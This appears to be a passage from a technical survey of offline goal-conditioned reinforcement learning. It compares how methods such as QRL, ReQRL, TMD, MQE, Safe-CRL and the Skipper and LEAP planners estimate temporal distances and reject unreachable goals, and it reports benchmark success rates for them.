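Their method, Eik-QRL, keeps QRL's push on all distances but replaces the limit on recorded steps with a penalty on (‖∇ₛd‖ − 1)².

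Training therefore needs only a collection of states and goals, not the steps between them. Walls affect the distances only as areas with no recorded states, where the distance can rise steeply. A one-way door has no effect, because a list of states doesn't record which way the agent went through. The theory excludes such doors by assuming that the distance to a goal is locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that it never jumps.

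The assumption that the agent can move equally well in every direction suits the point but not the ant. The ant's state has 29 numbers, most of which describe its body and legs. Giammarino and Qureshi therefore added Eik-HiQRL, which applies the constraint only to the ant's position in the maze and trains a separate, ordinary value function to control the legs. In the giant ant maze with navigate data, QRL succeeded 0% of the time, Eik-QRL 8% and Eik-HiQRL 59%.

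Most of that gain comes from the two-level design. With longer training, that design succeeded 66% of the time with the Eikonal constraint and 67% with QRL's original constraint. The Eikonal constraint helped more in giant mazes with stitch data, where it raised success from 52% to 61% for the ant and from 40% to 69% for the humanoid.

Giammarino and Qureshi also measured how often agents touched a wall, which is closer to the problem of leaks. In the giant point maze with navigate data, QRL reached 69% of goals but touched walls 60% of the time. Eik-QRL reached 82% and touched walls 18% of the time. However, when QRL used the same two-level policy as Eik-QRL, its contact time fell to 20%, so the slope constraint explains little of that reduction.

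In manipulation tasks, Eik-HiQRL succeeded 12% of the time with one cube, compared with 31% for HIQL, and scored about the same as HIQL in the scene task. Giammarino and Qureshi explain that grasping an object or pressing a lock button can change the true distance abruptly, which conflicts with a constraint that keeps the slope of the learned distance at 1. Irreversible steps are an extreme case of this problem.

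### Movements over a short horizon

Yamada and colleagues object that the Eikonal constraint misrepresents what many agents can do. A car, for example, can't slide sideways, but it can reach a spot beside it by manoeuvring. In a simplified model, the car's sideways speed is its heading angle times its driving speed. It could turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse, spending 0.2 units of time on each step.

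| After | Heading | Forward position | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving forward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Turning back | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Reversing | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The car ends up facing the way it began, but 0.04 units to the side. This takes 0.8 units of time, so moving sideways takes 20 units of time per unit of distance. Halving the length of each phase raises this to 40, and the time per unit of distance grows without limit as the phases shrink.

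A constraint based only on what the car can do at a single instant therefore leaves the sideways slope of the distance unlimited. The Eikonal constraint limits it to 1, as if the car could slide sideways at full speed. Yamada and colleagues' method, ReQRL, instead considers every displacement δ that the agent can achieve within a short time τ. If R(s) is the set of these displacements, the constraint is

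max over δ in R(s) of −∇ₛd(s, g) · δ = τ.

In other words, the best movement available in time τ should bring the goal closer by τ. For the car with τ = 0.8, this limits the sideways slope to 20. If the agent can move equally well in every direction at speed 1, this reduces to the Eikonal equation.

To estimate R(s), ReQRL fits a linear model to the recorded steps and works out where it could take the agent in k steps. Yamada and colleagues used 1 step for the point, 12 for the ant and 48 for the humanoid. This model ignores walls, so ReQRL adds a separate condition at the edge of the maze:

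ν(s) · ∇ₛd(s, g) ≥ 0,

where ν(s) points into the wall. Moving towards the wall must not reduce the distance to the goal. This acts directly against leaks, because a leak makes a place beside the wall look close to a goal behind it.

The table gives success rates in per cent from Yamada and colleagues' experiments. GAS, one of the strongest earlier agents, plans over a graph of key states and doesn't use a quasimetric network.

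| Task | QRL | Eik-HiQRL | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 59 | 60 | 81 | 71 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 41 | 67 | 72 |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 0 | 9 | 83 | 92 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 3 | 63 | 89 | 82 |
| Car, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 5 | 45 | 31 |

ReQRL did best on all six car datasets, which fits the argument about sideways motion. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, the ant touched walls 4% of the time with ReQRL, 7% with Eik-HiQRL and 16% with QRL. The new constraints may not explain the whole difference from Eik-HiQRL, because ReQRL also gives its low-level policy the coordinates of each subgoal instead of a learned code.

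The boundary condition doesn't enable ReQRL to detect whether a goal is closed off. It treats the edge of the area covered by the recorded positions as the wall, so it can't distinguish an open corridor that the agent never visited from a real wall. In the mazes, the distance network also receives only positions. If a door were sometimes locked, the network would give the same distance either way, unless the designer added the lock's state to its inputs. Yamada and colleagues' proofs, like those for QRL, assume finite distances.

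### Does the quasimetric constraint help or hinder?

ReQRL and Eik-HiQRL both build the triangle inequality into the network that estimates long distances. Kang and colleagues argue that this can interfere with learning, because Bellman updates can produce intermediate values that violate the inequality. Wang and colleagues avoided Q-learning for the same reason.

To test this, they replaced LAN inside LAVL with other designs. The table gives success rates (%) under the strongest penalty on sudden changes.

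| Network inside LAVL | Ant, giant maze, stitch | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| LAN | 78 | 87 |
| Interval embedding | 78 | 20 |
| Metric Residual Network | 73 | 13 |
| Symmetric distance | 77 | 14 |

The choice of design hardly mattered in the maze. The gap in the scene task is very large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because LAN receives all 40 numbers of the current state while the other designs receive it compressed to 10. LAVL compresses each goal to 10 numbers before encoding it, and the other designs use the same encoder for the goal and the current state, so the current state has to be compressed too.

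Another experiment seems to avoid this handicap. Kang and colleagues tried three networks in GCXVL, an agent that learns values with a different loss. With one cube, the interval embedding succeeded 28% of the time at the best of three settings, compared with 47% for an ordinary network and 54% for LAN. With two cubes, the interval embedding succeeded 40% of the time, the ordinary network 37% and LAN 51%. So the quasimetric constraint probably hinders learning in some manipulation tasks, though by less than the scene results suggest.

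There is little sign of harm in mazes. ReQRL, which uses an interval embedding, succeeded 79% of the time with the humanoid in the giant maze with stitch data, compared with 80% for LAVL. ReQRL did better than LAVL in the large humanoid maze (89% against 72%) and worse in the giant ant maze (67% against 82%), although the two papers trained and evaluated their agents differently.

A symmetric network can't represent a one-way door, yet it scored 77% in the giant ant maze, almost the same as the best designs. The maze tasks evidently don't require a network to represent one-way barriers, so their scores can't show which design would recognise a closed-off goal. The one-way-door example favours the quasimetric networks, because they can put A 100 steps from C and still give the correct distance for every reachable pair, which LAN cannot do.

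## Temporal distances when outcomes are uncertain

The distances in the last two sections mostly assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. QRL, for example, puts C one step from B even if the door between them opens on only one attempt in ten.

Two measures from the first section do take the failures into account. Let H be the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. One measure is the average of H, and the other is the average of γ^H, converted back to steps. The table shows both for an agent in B that keeps trying the door, with γ = 0.99.

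| Door from B to C | QRL's limit | Expected steps | Discounted distance in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens on 1 try in 10, and the agent can retry | 1 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Opens on the first try with a 10% chance, otherwise jams for good | 1 | ∞ | 230 |
| Never opens | none | ∞ | ∞ |

QRL assigns the same distance to the first three doors, and the expected number of steps is the same for the last two. The discounted distance is different for all four, but it does this by counting risk as extra delay.

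### How many steps a risk is worth

In the first section's example, the agent had a 90% chance of reaching the goal after 10 steps and otherwise never reached it, which gave the goal a value of 0.814. A goal that the agent is certain to reach after about 20.5 steps has the same value, so the 10% risk of never reaching the goal counts as about 10.5 extra steps.

Discounting acts as a kind of risk. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes a standard equivalence between a discounted problem and an undiscounted one in which every step has a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay lowers the value of reaching the goal as much as a 1% chance of the run ending first. The choice of γ therefore also determines how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk of failure.

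| Chance of permanent failure | Equivalent delay, γ = 0.99 | Equivalent delay, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 step | 10 steps |
| 10% | 10.5 steps | 105 steps |
| 50% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 99% | 458 steps | 4,603 steps |

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. If the route through the storm takes 10 steps and has a 10% chance of a crash, an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers that route to a safe detour of 21 steps. With γ = 0.999, the agent prefers any safe detour shorter than about 115 steps. The choice of γ therefore determines how many extra steps the agent will take to avoid a crash, though few designers choose it with this trade-off in mind.

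A planner that knows all the probabilities can keep risk and delay separate. Kolobov and colleagues proposed choosing the policies most likely to reach the goal and using cost only to break ties between them. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two versions of this rule. One counts only the cost of runs that reach the goal. The other also counts the cost of failed runs, up to the point where the goal becomes impossible to reach.

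Some learned distances leave out failures. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) describes a distance defined as the average number of steps from one state to another, counting only episodes in which the agent visited both. For the risky goal above, this distance is 10 steps whether the chance of success is 90% or 1%.

Leaving out failures can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent at s has a 1% chance of stepping to w, from which it reaches g in one more step. Otherwise it follows a corridor that reaches g after 100 steps without passing through w. Among successful attempts, s to w and w to g take 1 step each, but s to g takes 99 steps on average. The discounted distances, in the same order, are 459, 1 and 98 steps. These obey the inequality because the small chance of reaching w makes the discounted distance from s to w large.

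### Discounted occupancy

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, showed how to learn a distance of this kind from trajectories. They start from the discounted state occupancy, which for a policy π is

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(the agent is at g after k steps from s), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the probability that an agent starting at s is at g when it stops, if it has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step.

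Occupancy alone is a poor measure of distance because it also depends on how long the agent stays at the goal. In the four rooms, suppose the agent that collected the data always walked from A to B. From B it went back to A half the time and through the door to C the other half, and then stayed in C. The table gives the occupancies for an agent that starts in B, with γ = 0.99.

| Goal | Occupancy from B | Occupancy from the goal itself | Ratio | Distance in steps |
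|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0097 | 0.0196 | 0.495 | 70 |
| C | 0.971 | 1 | 0.971 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | ∞ |

The occupancy of C is 100 times that of A, mostly because the agent never leaves C. Dividing p(g | s) by p(g | g), the occupancy of g when the agent starts there, removes this effect. The agent adds nothing to the occupancy of g until it first arrives, after H steps, and from then on its future is the same as if it had started there. The ratio therefore equals the average of γ^H.

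Myers and colleagues define their *successor distance* as the logarithm of the inverted ratio, under the best policy:

d(s, g) = min over policies π of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)].

Dividing this by log(1/γ) converts it to steps. If outcomes are certain, the result is the ordinary temporal distance. For the risky goal above, it is 20.5 steps.

The triangle inequality holds because the agent can always go to a waypoint w first and then to g. The steps of the two legs add up, so the powers of γ multiply, and the average for the whole trip is at least the product of the averages for the two legs. The best policy for reaching g does at least as well as this. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). For example, if γ = 0.99, each leg takes 10 steps with a 10% risk of permanent failure, and there is no better route, then both sides equal about 41 steps.

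The proof requires discrete states. Myers and colleagues note that the distance may be infinite when some states can't be reached from others, which is the correct value for an unreachable goal.

### From a matching game to a distance

Estimating an occupancy directly is hard when the states are images or long lists of numbers. Contrastive learning turns it into a matching problem. The algorithm samples a batch of states and actions from the data and gives each a goal from later in the same trajectory, a random number of steps ahead. A network then scores every state and action in the batch against every goal, and the loss is low when the true pairs get the highest scores. With enough data, the score approaches

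f(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) − a constant,

where p(g) is how common the goal is in the data overall. Subtracting f(s, a, g) from f(g, a, g) cancels both p(g) and the constant, and leaves the logarithm of the ratio that defines the distance. This subtraction is the "change of variables" that makes contrastive scores into a quasimetric.

Contrastive Metric Distillation (CMD) has two versions. CMD-1 defines the score as c(g) − d(s, a, g), where d is a Metric Residual Network, and discards c after training. CMD-2 first trains ordinary contrastive features, then fits a quasimetric network to the distances derived from them.

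The matching also partly fills the gap left by hindsight relabelling. If a batch contains C as a state and A as another state's goal, training treats the pair "from C, to A" as a mismatch and lowers its score. But the pressure to lower a score weakens roughly in proportion to the estimated ratio, so at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times weaker at a distance of 458 steps than at 0. Like QRL's push, it leaves an impossible goal at a large, finite distance that depends on training.

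In a simple two-dimensional navigation task with four kinds of trajectories, CMD reached about 80% of random goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. On the two large mazes of an older ant benchmark, CMD-1 succeeded 68% and 75% of the time, compared with 53% and 52% for QRL and 49% and 54% for Contrastive RL, which learns similar features without a quasimetric network. This is good evidence that the triangle inequality helps contrastive learning.

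### Temporal Metric Distillation

The successor distance is defined for the best policy, but contrastive learning estimates the distance for the policy that collected the data. In the table of occupancies, the distance from B to A is 70 steps because the data-collecting agent went through the one-way door half the time. An agent trying to reach A can get there in one step. A large contrastive distance may therefore reflect how the data-collecting agent behaved rather than how hard the goal is to reach.

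Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, address this with Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD). It trains a quasimetric network that can measure distances from a state, and also from a state together with a chosen action. The loss has three terms:

- **Contrastive term.** This is the matching loss described above, with −d((s, a), g) as the score. It fits the distances of the data-collecting policy.
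- **Action invariance.** This term pushes d(s, (s, a)) to 0 for every action a, because choosing an action costs no time. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) can then be no larger than d((s, a), g) for any action, including the best one.
- **Temporal consistency.** This term pushes exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards the average of γ · exp(−d(s′, g)) over the next states s′ that the action can lead to.

In B, the action of walking to A is 1 step from A, and going through the door is infinitely far from A. Action invariance lowers the B-to-A distance from 70 steps to 1. If the walk left the agent stuck forever half the time, the consistency term would keep the distance at 70. TMD thus takes the best case over the agent's choices but averages over chance, whereas QRL takes the best case over both.

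The consistency loss for an estimate d and a target d′ is exp(d − d′) − d. If the targets vary, the loss is lowest on average when exp(−d) equals the average of exp(−d′). A next state from which the goal is impossible adds a probability of 0 to that average, whereas averaging the distances themselves would give infinity.

Myers and colleagues prove that an idealised version of TMD converges to the best policy's distance if the data-collecting policy covers all states and actions. Without full coverage, missing records are a problem again. In practice, the action-invariance term pairs each state with actions from elsewhere in the batch, including actions that nobody tried in that state. If the network underestimates the distance after one of these actions, the triangle inequality lowers the estimate for the state too, which could cause a false acceptance.

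The table gives success rates in per cent on some OGBench tasks. The mazes with random teleporters test uncertain outcomes most directly. GCIVL, from the previous section, uses an ordinary network.

| Task | QRL | Contrastive RL | CMD | TMD | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, teleport maze, stitch | 9 | 4 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| Ant, teleport maze, explore | 2 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| Ant from images, teleport maze, stitch | 1 | 32 | 36 | 39 | 1 |
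| Humanoid, medium maze, stitch | 18 | 36 | 65 | 69 | 12 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 4 | 4 | 9 | 23 | 1 |

TMD did far better than QRL in the teleport mazes, as the theory predicts. When Myers and colleagues removed either constraint from TMD in the point teleport maze, its success fell to about the level of QRL and Contrastive RL, and it fell even further when they removed the contrastive term.

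GCIVL's win in the first row is another case in which success doesn't measure accuracy. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kind of loss GCIVL uses overestimates values when outcomes are random, because it gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. An agent using GCIVL still reached more goals than one using TMD.

### Multistep Quasimetric Estimation

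TMD's consistency term passes information back one step at a time, and errors build up over long trips. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a term that can jump many steps at once. Their method, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), picks a waypoint w that lies k steps later on the recorded trajectory and pushes

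exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards the average of γᵏ · exp(−d(w, g)).

In most of the experiments, k is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise averages about 20, unless the trajectory's sampled goal comes sooner. MQE drops the contrastive term and softens action invariance to (exp(−d(s, (s, a))) − 1)². This expression levels off for large violations, which makes training more stable.

The jumps are essential to MQE. On the giant humanoid maze with stitch data, it succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% when k was always 50 and 0% when k was always 1. Action invariance mattered too, since none of the alternatives Zheng and colleagues tried in its place succeeded more than 11.3% of the time.

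Across 19 OGBench datasets, MQE had an average success rate of 36.3%, compared with 18.7% for HIQL, 13.0% for TMD and 9.8% for QRL. Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" ant maze, 1.5 times the size of the giant one in each dimension, where a trip can take 4,000 steps. Trained only on short trajectories, MQE reached 27.6% of the goals in this maze, and no other method exceeded 0.5%.

They also tested the method on a real robot arm, using a photograph to specify the goal. The arm put a single object in place in 12 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for the next best method. When the goal required moving four objects in turn, it succeeded in 2 of 15 trials, and the other methods never succeeded.

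These gains make the distance somewhat harder to interpret. The estimate between s and w reflects the route the data-collecting agent followed, including its detours and any risks it took. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and full coverage, the resulting policy is at least as good as the data-collecting policy for every goal. They don't prove that the distance matches the best policy's, so an MQE distance is probably between the data-collecting policy's distance and the best policy's.

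Unusually, MQE should keep increasing its distance estimate for an impossible goal for as long as training continues. Its multistep term compares each state with every goal in the batch, including the impossible pair "from C, to A". Every waypoint after C is C again, so the target is always k steps more than the current estimate, and the upward push doesn't weaken as the estimate grows. This is desirable when the true distance is infinite, but the paper doesn't examine it, and the network's shared weights may well interfere.

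Zheng and colleagues didn't include the teleport mazes in their benchmark. Zemtsov and colleagues later ran MQE on the ant teleport maze with navigate data, where it succeeded 49% of the time. HIQL and two other methods scored between 46% and 53% there, but between 93% and 95% in a maze of the same size without teleporters. Random outcomes evidently remain hard for very different kinds of agents, though some of the drop may be due to bad luck that no policy could avoid.

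### What surviving trajectories leave out

The contrastive term also has a problem when failure ends the episode, for example when a walking robot falls over. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) shows that Contrastive RL then overestimates how well the agent can reach some goals.

This happens because training samples goals only from the part of the trajectory before the failure and scales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that two actions each bring a robot to its goal on step 5. The robot stays there indefinitely after the first action, but falls just after step 10 after the second. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time that the robot spends at the goal is 0.961 after the first action and 0.056 after the second. But the second trajectory contains only 10 usable states, and 6 of them are at the goal. Scaling raises its share to 0.588, so the first action looks only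 1.6 times better than the second, instead of 17 times.

Li and colleagues' first proposition gives the correct quantity. The goal-reaching value of an action is the discounted occupancy that comes before any failure:

Q(s, a, g) = Σₕ (1 − γ)γʰ⁻¹ P(the agent is at g after h steps and has not yet failed), for h = 1, 2, 3, …

The occupancy summed over all goals is less than 1 if the agent can fail. The paper calls this sum, Z(s, a), the *survival mass*. It is the probability that a random stopping time, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, comes before the failure. A recorded trajectory with L usable states has a survival mass of 1 − γᴸ, and Contrastive RL in effect divides by this number. At γ = 0.99, that multiplies the apparent occupancy by 10.5 for a trajectory that fails after 10 steps and by 1.6 for one that fails after 100. The factor is never below 1, so the error is always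 an overestimate.

The overestimate affects only goals on trajectories that later failed. If a robot falls on the way to a distant goal, that run supplies only nearer goals, which correctly lowers the distant goal's share. The bias is therefore worst for goals close to danger. CMD and TMD also sample goals from later in the same trajectory, so they presumably share the problem, but Li and colleagues tested only Contrastive RL.

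Safe-CRL weights each example in the matching loss by its trajectory's survival mass, so that short failed runs count for less. It also trains a small network to predict Z from whether the agent survived to a random time, and adds log Z to the score when training the policy.

The goal from the start of this section shows why both are needed. Suppose the 10% of runs that fail do so almost at once. Their survival mass is close to 0, so the weighting nearly removes them from training, and the agent appears to reach the goal with certainty after 10 steps. Adding log Z, which is about log 0.9, restores the missing 10.5 steps.

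Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with a version of Contrastive RL on 12 simulated tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Safe-CRL spent more time at the goal and survived longer on all 12. On one humanoid task with pitfalls, its average time at the goal rose from 8 steps to 474. On another humanoid task, nearly all of the gain came from log Z. The time at the goal was 14 steps with neither change, 28 with the weighting alone, 289 with log Z alone and 297 with both.

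The share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once is a closer measure of strict reachability. That share rose on seven tasks and fell on the other five. Safe-CRL rewards an agent for arriving and staying safe, which is usually what a designer wants, but reachability is only about whether the agent can arrive.

Survival mass also captures only failures that end the episode. When the agent enters C in the one-way-door example, the episode continues, so Z stays at 1 even though the agent can no longer reach A or B. Z also stays at 1 when a robot breaks a cup and keeps working.

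### Reading a high or low score

An accurate discounted score is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. The score is the average of γ^H, where H is the number of steps taken to reach the goal. A run that reaches the goal contributes at most 1 to this average, and a run that never does contributes 0. A score of 0.814 therefore means that the best policy has at least an 81.4% chance of reaching the goal, whether the score is below 1 because of risk or delay.

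A low score is harder to interpret. At γ = 0.99, a score of 0.1 could mean certain arrival after 229 steps, a 50% chance of arriving after 160 steps, or a 10% chance of arriving almost at once. A system that rejected all three goals would miss one it was certain to reach given enough time.

Two scores with different discount factors would help separate these cases. With γ = 0.999, the goal with a 10% risk scores 0.891, and the certain one at 20.5 steps scores 0.980. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps more of the information by learning, for each t, the probability that the agent hasn't reached the goal after t steps. For the risky goal, this curve drops from 1 to 0.1 at step 10 and stays there. For the certain goal, it drops to 0 at about step 20. If a run stopped after c steps without reaching the goal, training uses it as evidence only about those c steps. The curve can't show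 what happens beyond the longest runs in the data, so a goal that takes longer to reach can look the same as an impossible one.

What a high score guarantees also depends on how the method learned it. Under CMD, an accurate high score means that the data-collecting agent often reached the goal, so the goal is reachable. A low score may only mean that this agent seldom went there. TMD and MQE can raise such low scores by considering better actions, but this also makes them more sensitive to mistaken estimates for untried actions. Where failure ends episodes, a high contrastive score near a hazard may come from short runs that ended in failure. The experiments on these methods didn't measure false acceptances or false rejections.

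## A separate evaluator that rejects infeasible targets

Planners that generate their own subgoals sometimes generate impossible ones, so they are a natural test for reachability estimates. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao and colleagues used small environments where a computer can calculate the true distance to every goal. They measured the error in a learned distance estimate for impossible goals and how often the planner chose those goals.

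Their planners contain a generator, a network that generates states for the agent to aim for. These states, or sets of them, are the "targets" in the title. Most are reachable, but some don't exist or can't be reached. Zhao and colleagues doubt that improving generators one by one will ever eliminate such mistakes, so they leave the generator unchanged and add a second network, the evaluator, to reject infeasible targets. A rejection does little harm, because the planner can ask for another subgoal, explore at random or skip a training update.

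An unreachable subgoal does harm because planners score a subgoal by adding the value of the final state to the reward the agent collects on the way there. If the agent can't reach the subgoal, it ends up somewhere else, but the planner still counts the value of the imagined state. In the sword-and-shield game from the first section, the agent has to collect both items before it meets a monster. A state where the agent stands beside the monster with both items has a high value, so a planner that wrongly estimates it to be two steps away will pursue it.

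### Predicting when the agent will arrive

The evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent needs to reach g for the first time from s if it follows its current policy. This number can differ from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator predicts a distribution. Training takes a recorded step from s to s′ and applies the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is

- 0 if s′ satisfies the goal,
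- ∞ if the episode ends at s′ without satisfying the goal, as when the agent steps into lava,
- otherwise the evaluator's own estimate for s′, given the action that the current policy would take there.

The evaluator outputs a histogram with a catch-all bin, as in Search on the Replay Buffer. In the experiments, the first 15 of 16 bins held the probabilities of arriving in exactly 1, 2, …, 15 steps, and the last held the remaining probability. As in that paper, repeated updates on a pair whose target can't be reached move all the probability into the last bin.

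The probability of arriving within a budget of τ steps is the sum of the first τ bins:

P(D ≤ τ) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_τ, for τ up to 15.

One network therefore covers every budget up to 15. Suppose an agent reaches a goal after 3 steps 50% of the time, reaches it after 5 steps 30% of the time, and falls into lava the other 20%. The table compares this goal with three others.

| Goal | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 15 steps | Last bin |
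|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, as described | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Certain, after 12 steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain, after 20 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The histogram separates risk from delay for the first two goals, which a single discounted value can't do. But the last two rows are identical, so the evaluator can't distinguish a goal 20 steps away from an impossible one. This is a mild flaw in a planner, which can usually find a closer subgoal along the way. More bins would help, but the evaluator would have more outputs to learn.

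The histogram can also supply the discounted values that some planners need. The designer keeps the probabilities, replaces each bin's value of t steps with a discount of γ^t, and chooses a value for the last bin. With γ = 0.99, the risky goal scores 0.94 if the last bin counts as 16 steps and 0.77 if it counts as never. A goal that the agent never reaches scores 0.85 in the first case and 0 in the second. Counting the last bin as a delay makes sense when the agent gives up on a subgoal after a fixed time and continues from wherever it is. For deciding whether a subgoal belongs in a plan at all, 0 is the right score, although it also excludes the goal at 20 steps.

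### The pairs that never come up

The rule pushes every impossible pair that comes up in training into the last bin. Zhao and colleagues argue that impossible pairs usually don't come up, because most planning agents train only on goals that some trajectory reached. The agents then have to judge imagined goals that no trajectory could reach. More training of the same kind doesn't correct the resulting errors, because it still leaves out the pairs the network gets wrong.

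The first section showed that future relabelling leaves out every impossible pair. Drawing substitute goals from anywhere in the same episode includes some of these pairs but misses others, as the sword-and-shield game shows. The agent can never drop an item, so the states fall into four groups according to which items it holds. The table shows which trips between groups are impossible, and whether the start and end of each impossible trip can occur in the same episode.

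| From \ To | Neither item | Sword only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | open | open | open | open |
| Sword only | closed, same episode | open | closed, never same episode | open |
| Shield only | closed, same episode | closed, never same episode | open | open |
| Both | closed, same episode | closed, same episode | closed, same episode | open |

An agent that picks up the sword and then the shield passes through "neither", "sword only" and "both". Relabelling within that episode can pair a later state with an earlier one as its goal, which covers three of the seven closed-off trips. Episodes in which the agent picks up the shield first add two more. No episode contains both a state with only the sword and a state with only the shield, so relabelling never produces the remaining two, however long training runs. Short episodes leave out more trips. If an episode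 starts with the agent already holding both items, it holds both in every state, and relabelling produces none of the seven.

Zhao and colleagues add two sources of goals.

"Pertask" relabelling replaces the goal of a recorded step with a state from any episode on the same task. It can pair a sword-only state from one episode with a shield-only state from another. This gives the evaluator training examples of closed-off goals, and of reachable goals too far away to appear in the same short episode. It extends the "random" option of the original hindsight method to agents that train on many tasks. It can't supply nonexistent goals, since every substitute is a state the agent has visited.

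"Generate" relabelling substitutes a goal that the generator has imagined. If the goal is a nonexistent state, no recorded step ever arrives at it, so each update adds a step to the estimated distance from every starting point, until all the probability is in the last bin. The relabelling also covers any closed-off states that the generator happens to propose. The update rule separates possible goals from impossible ones without needing labels. However, the generator has to run during training as well as during planning.

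Training on goals from other episodes or from the generator leaves less training time for nearby goals, which matter most for choosing the next move. The standard mixture therefore draws 50% of its goals from the same episode, 25% from other episodes and 25% from the generator.

Future relabelling is a good choice for the generator, though a poor one for the evaluator. The evaluator learns what to reject from goals that no trajectory reached, but a generator trained on unreachable goals learns to propose them. In the experiments, generators that learned from future states proposed far fewer closed-off subgoals than those that learned from whole episodes or from other episodes.

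### Skipper in the sword-and-shield game

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 layouts of 12 by 12 cells for 1.5 million steps in total, with 20 random seeds. Training episodes could start from any state that didn't end the game. This speeds up learning but shortens episodes, which puts relabelling within an episode at a disadvantage. The agents were then tested on 80 new layouts, some with less lava than in training and some with more. They started each test without either item, at the edge furthest from the monster.

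The first agent, Skipper, builds a small graph each time it plans. The nodes are the current state and a set of generated states, and each edge holds an estimate of the reward and discount between two nodes. Skipper computes the best route through the graph and heads for the first node on it. About 3% of the generated states did not exist in the environment, and about 5% existed but could not be reached. The evaluator corrects Skipper's discount estimates so that an impossible subgoal loses its connection to the current state.

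Zhao and colleagues plot their results without tabulating exact values, but the curves clearly show that the evaluator made distance estimates much more accurate for both nonexistent and closed-off subgoals. Skipper chose such subgoals less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. Success increased most with an even mixture of goals from the same episode and goals from other episodes, as one would expect in a game where closed-off goals cause most of the trouble.

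The mixture of goal sources matters as much as the extra data. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) also trained Skipper's estimates on one source of goals at a time in an earlier version of the work, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*.

- With goals from the same episode only, the estimates were accurate for nearby reachable goals but poor for both kinds of impossible goal. Success on new layouts was mediocre.
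- With goals from other episodes only, the estimates were fairly good for closed-off goals and for distant reachable ones, but poor at short range. This agent had the lowest success of all.
- With generated goals only, the estimates were good for nonexistent goals and poor for most others, and success again suffered.

An agent can therefore be good at recognising unreachable goals and still perform worse than one that is not, because it no longer accurately estimates how far its next few steps will take it.

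The distance errors measure false acceptances and false rejections only indirectly. They are averages, and they treat the true distance of an impossible goal as 16, the highest value the evaluator can output. Suppose one evaluator estimates 14.5 steps for each of 20 impossible goals, while another estimates 16 for 18 of them and 1 for the other two. Both have an average error of 1.5. If a planner accepts goals within 10 steps, the first evaluator causes no false acceptances and the second causes two. Those two also look like the most convenient subgoals, because their estimated distance is only one step.

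How often the agent chose impossible subgoals is a more relevant measure, because it counts the false acceptances that affected a plan. It still differs from the false acceptance rate, because the planner also weighs how useful each subgoal looks and may ignore an impossible one that doesn't look useful. None of the measures counts false rejections directly. The errors for reachable goals at each distance give some idea of them, and the rise in success suggests that they did little harm.

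### LEAP and a game without closed-off goals

Skipper can recover from one bad node because its graph contains others. LEAP commits to a single chain of subgoals, and its feasibility score is reliable only for goals like those in its training data. If 8% of subgoals are bad, a chain of three picked at random has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad subgoal, and a chain of five has a 34% chance. LEAP's risk is higher than with random picks because its search favours impossible subgoals that look close.

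LEAP failed so often on the 12 by 12 layouts that Zhao and colleagues found the results hard to interpret, so they moved to 8 by 8 layouts with at most three subgoals per plan. There, the new training mixtures reduced the share of nonexistent and closed-off subgoals in LEAP's plans, and success on new layouts rose.

LEAP did best with half same-episode goals and half generated ones, even though closed-off goals are the main difficulty in this game and goals from other episodes address it more directly. This is probably because most generated goals are reachable. Training on them made LEAP's estimates for ordinary subgoals more accurate, so part of its improvement probably has nothing to do with rejecting impossible goals. In Skipper, however, generated goals seem to have made the estimates for reachable goals somewhat worse.

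A second game, RDS, helps separate the two problems. It has lava but no items to collect, so picking something up never makes a goal unreachable, and the generator's only mistakes are states that don't exist. Skipper did well in RDS even without help, and the mixture with the most generated goals improved it further. LEAP gained much more than it had in the sword-and-shield game.

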